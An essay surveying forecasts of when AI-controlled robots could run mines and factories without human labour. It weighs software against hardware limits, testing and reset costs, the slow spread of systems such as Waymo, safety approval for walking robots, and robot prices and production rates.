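In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could run and expand mines, factories and power plants with no human labour, a much higher bar than general capability in robots. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. They agree that it would take something like general-purpose robotics, unless very intelligent systems invent a different route, such as tiny machines based on biology.

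Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their control software, which AI companies are improving quickly and could copy into every robot already built. Lee thinks their bodies, particularly the hands, are also inadequate and wear out too soon. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week can't do enough work to justify its cost, however good its software is. The checklist's test is to have skilled people control today's robots remotely. If the robots can do a job at a good speed for months without repairs, the missing input is software. Otherwise, better software won't be enough.

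### Would AI researchers speed up robotics?

Cotra's forecast depends partly on a big increase in the general intelligence of AI systems. Many accounts of very fast AI progress go further and assume that capable robots will follow soon after AI can do AI research. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that these accounts rarely identify what remains to be solved. Automated researchers could design better learning algorithms and simulations, but someone would still have to try a new robot controller on a robot, whereas they can test a new language model inside a computer.

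Hardware is even slower to improve. The essay cites a robot hand that can lift only 4 kilograms, while an average man can lift about 20 with each hand. It also describes British government-funded projects on artificial muscles and electronic skin. AI could propose materials and sensor layouts, but simulating a skin is a poor substitute for testing it through a month of hard use.

A simple formula shows how much the slow parts matter. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project goes

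1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. With half the work sped up tenfold, the answer is only 1.8. With nine tenths of it sped up tenfold, it is 5.3. The useful question is therefore how much physical work AI can move into a computer. Training in simulation did exactly this for walking, by turning most of the falls into computing. If AI systems learn to build accurate simulations of shirts, cupboards and cables, s will rise for hands too, and robotics could speed up a great deal.

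Testing would still limit progress, because a team needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, and about 3,000 for once in 1,000. Someone has to put the toys back on the floor each time. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* also notes the cost of hardware and resets, and that teams can cheat on a benchmark once it matters. Testing would go faster with more robots, but only if factories can build them.

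A commenter on the essay in Inference Magazine makes the best counterargument. People learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so a sufficiently intelligent AI should be able to do the same and could skip years of research by steering existing robots. Current systems are some way from that, but they are improving. Anthropic found that its earlier models ruined the performance of a robot policy they supervised, while its best recent models preserve most of that performance and help with tasks the policy can't do alone. If this continues, software could quite suddenly stop being the limit, and the number of jobs robots could do would then depend on the quality of their hardware.

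### From demonstration to deployment

Even a robot that works may take years to spread. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Lee visited Starship, which makes small delivery robots for pavements, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Lee guesses that the causes were the work of making the robots reliable and easy to repair, the cost of the people who look after them, and thin profits, rather than a missing invention.

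Deployed robots also often depend on people whom customers don't see. Brooks describes Waymo staff who answer passengers, others who send instructions to cars that need help, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. Waymo had enough people for ordinary days, but when a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars requested human confirmation at once that the requests piled up and stationary cars blocked junctions. Household robots that need occasional help would face the same problem whenever something unusual happened to thousands of them at once.

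Safety approval is a further obstacle for robots that walk. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power, but a balancing robot falls over without power, possibly onto someone nearby. Brooks calculates that doubling a robot's size in every dimension multiplies the energy it needs to move in the same way by at least eight, so the safety of small humanoids is little evidence that full-sized ones are safe. He advises people to stay three metres from a full-sized robot that is walking. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoids serving residents of a care home in 2036, and argue that this will remain fiction without progress on safety. Holson points out that a wheeled base with arms avoids much of the danger, and it could do a large share of the work.

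The delay should be shorter where mistakes do little harm. One of the companies Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, because a vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa harms nobody. Commercial laundries already use robots to fold towels for the same reason. The delay should be longest for robots such as care robots, which could seriously injure someone by dropping them.

Price matters too. Rivière and Denain estimate that a $20,000 robot replacing a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit would pay for itself in just over two years. At $130,000, the price they give for Figure's humanoid, it would take more than 14 years.

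Building enough robots takes time even if demand is strong. Cotra suggests that once production is clearly doubling every year, forecasters should extrapolate that trend, as they would for solar panels. If production doubled annually from 17,000 robots in 2025, the total ever built would reach 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2040. Lee estimates that getting from a working prototype to that many robots would take 10 to 20 years, so the two are closer on manufacturing than in their headline forecasts. But many of the robots built in the early years would have worn out by then, and Lee's weekly elbow repair would keep most of the others in the workshop.
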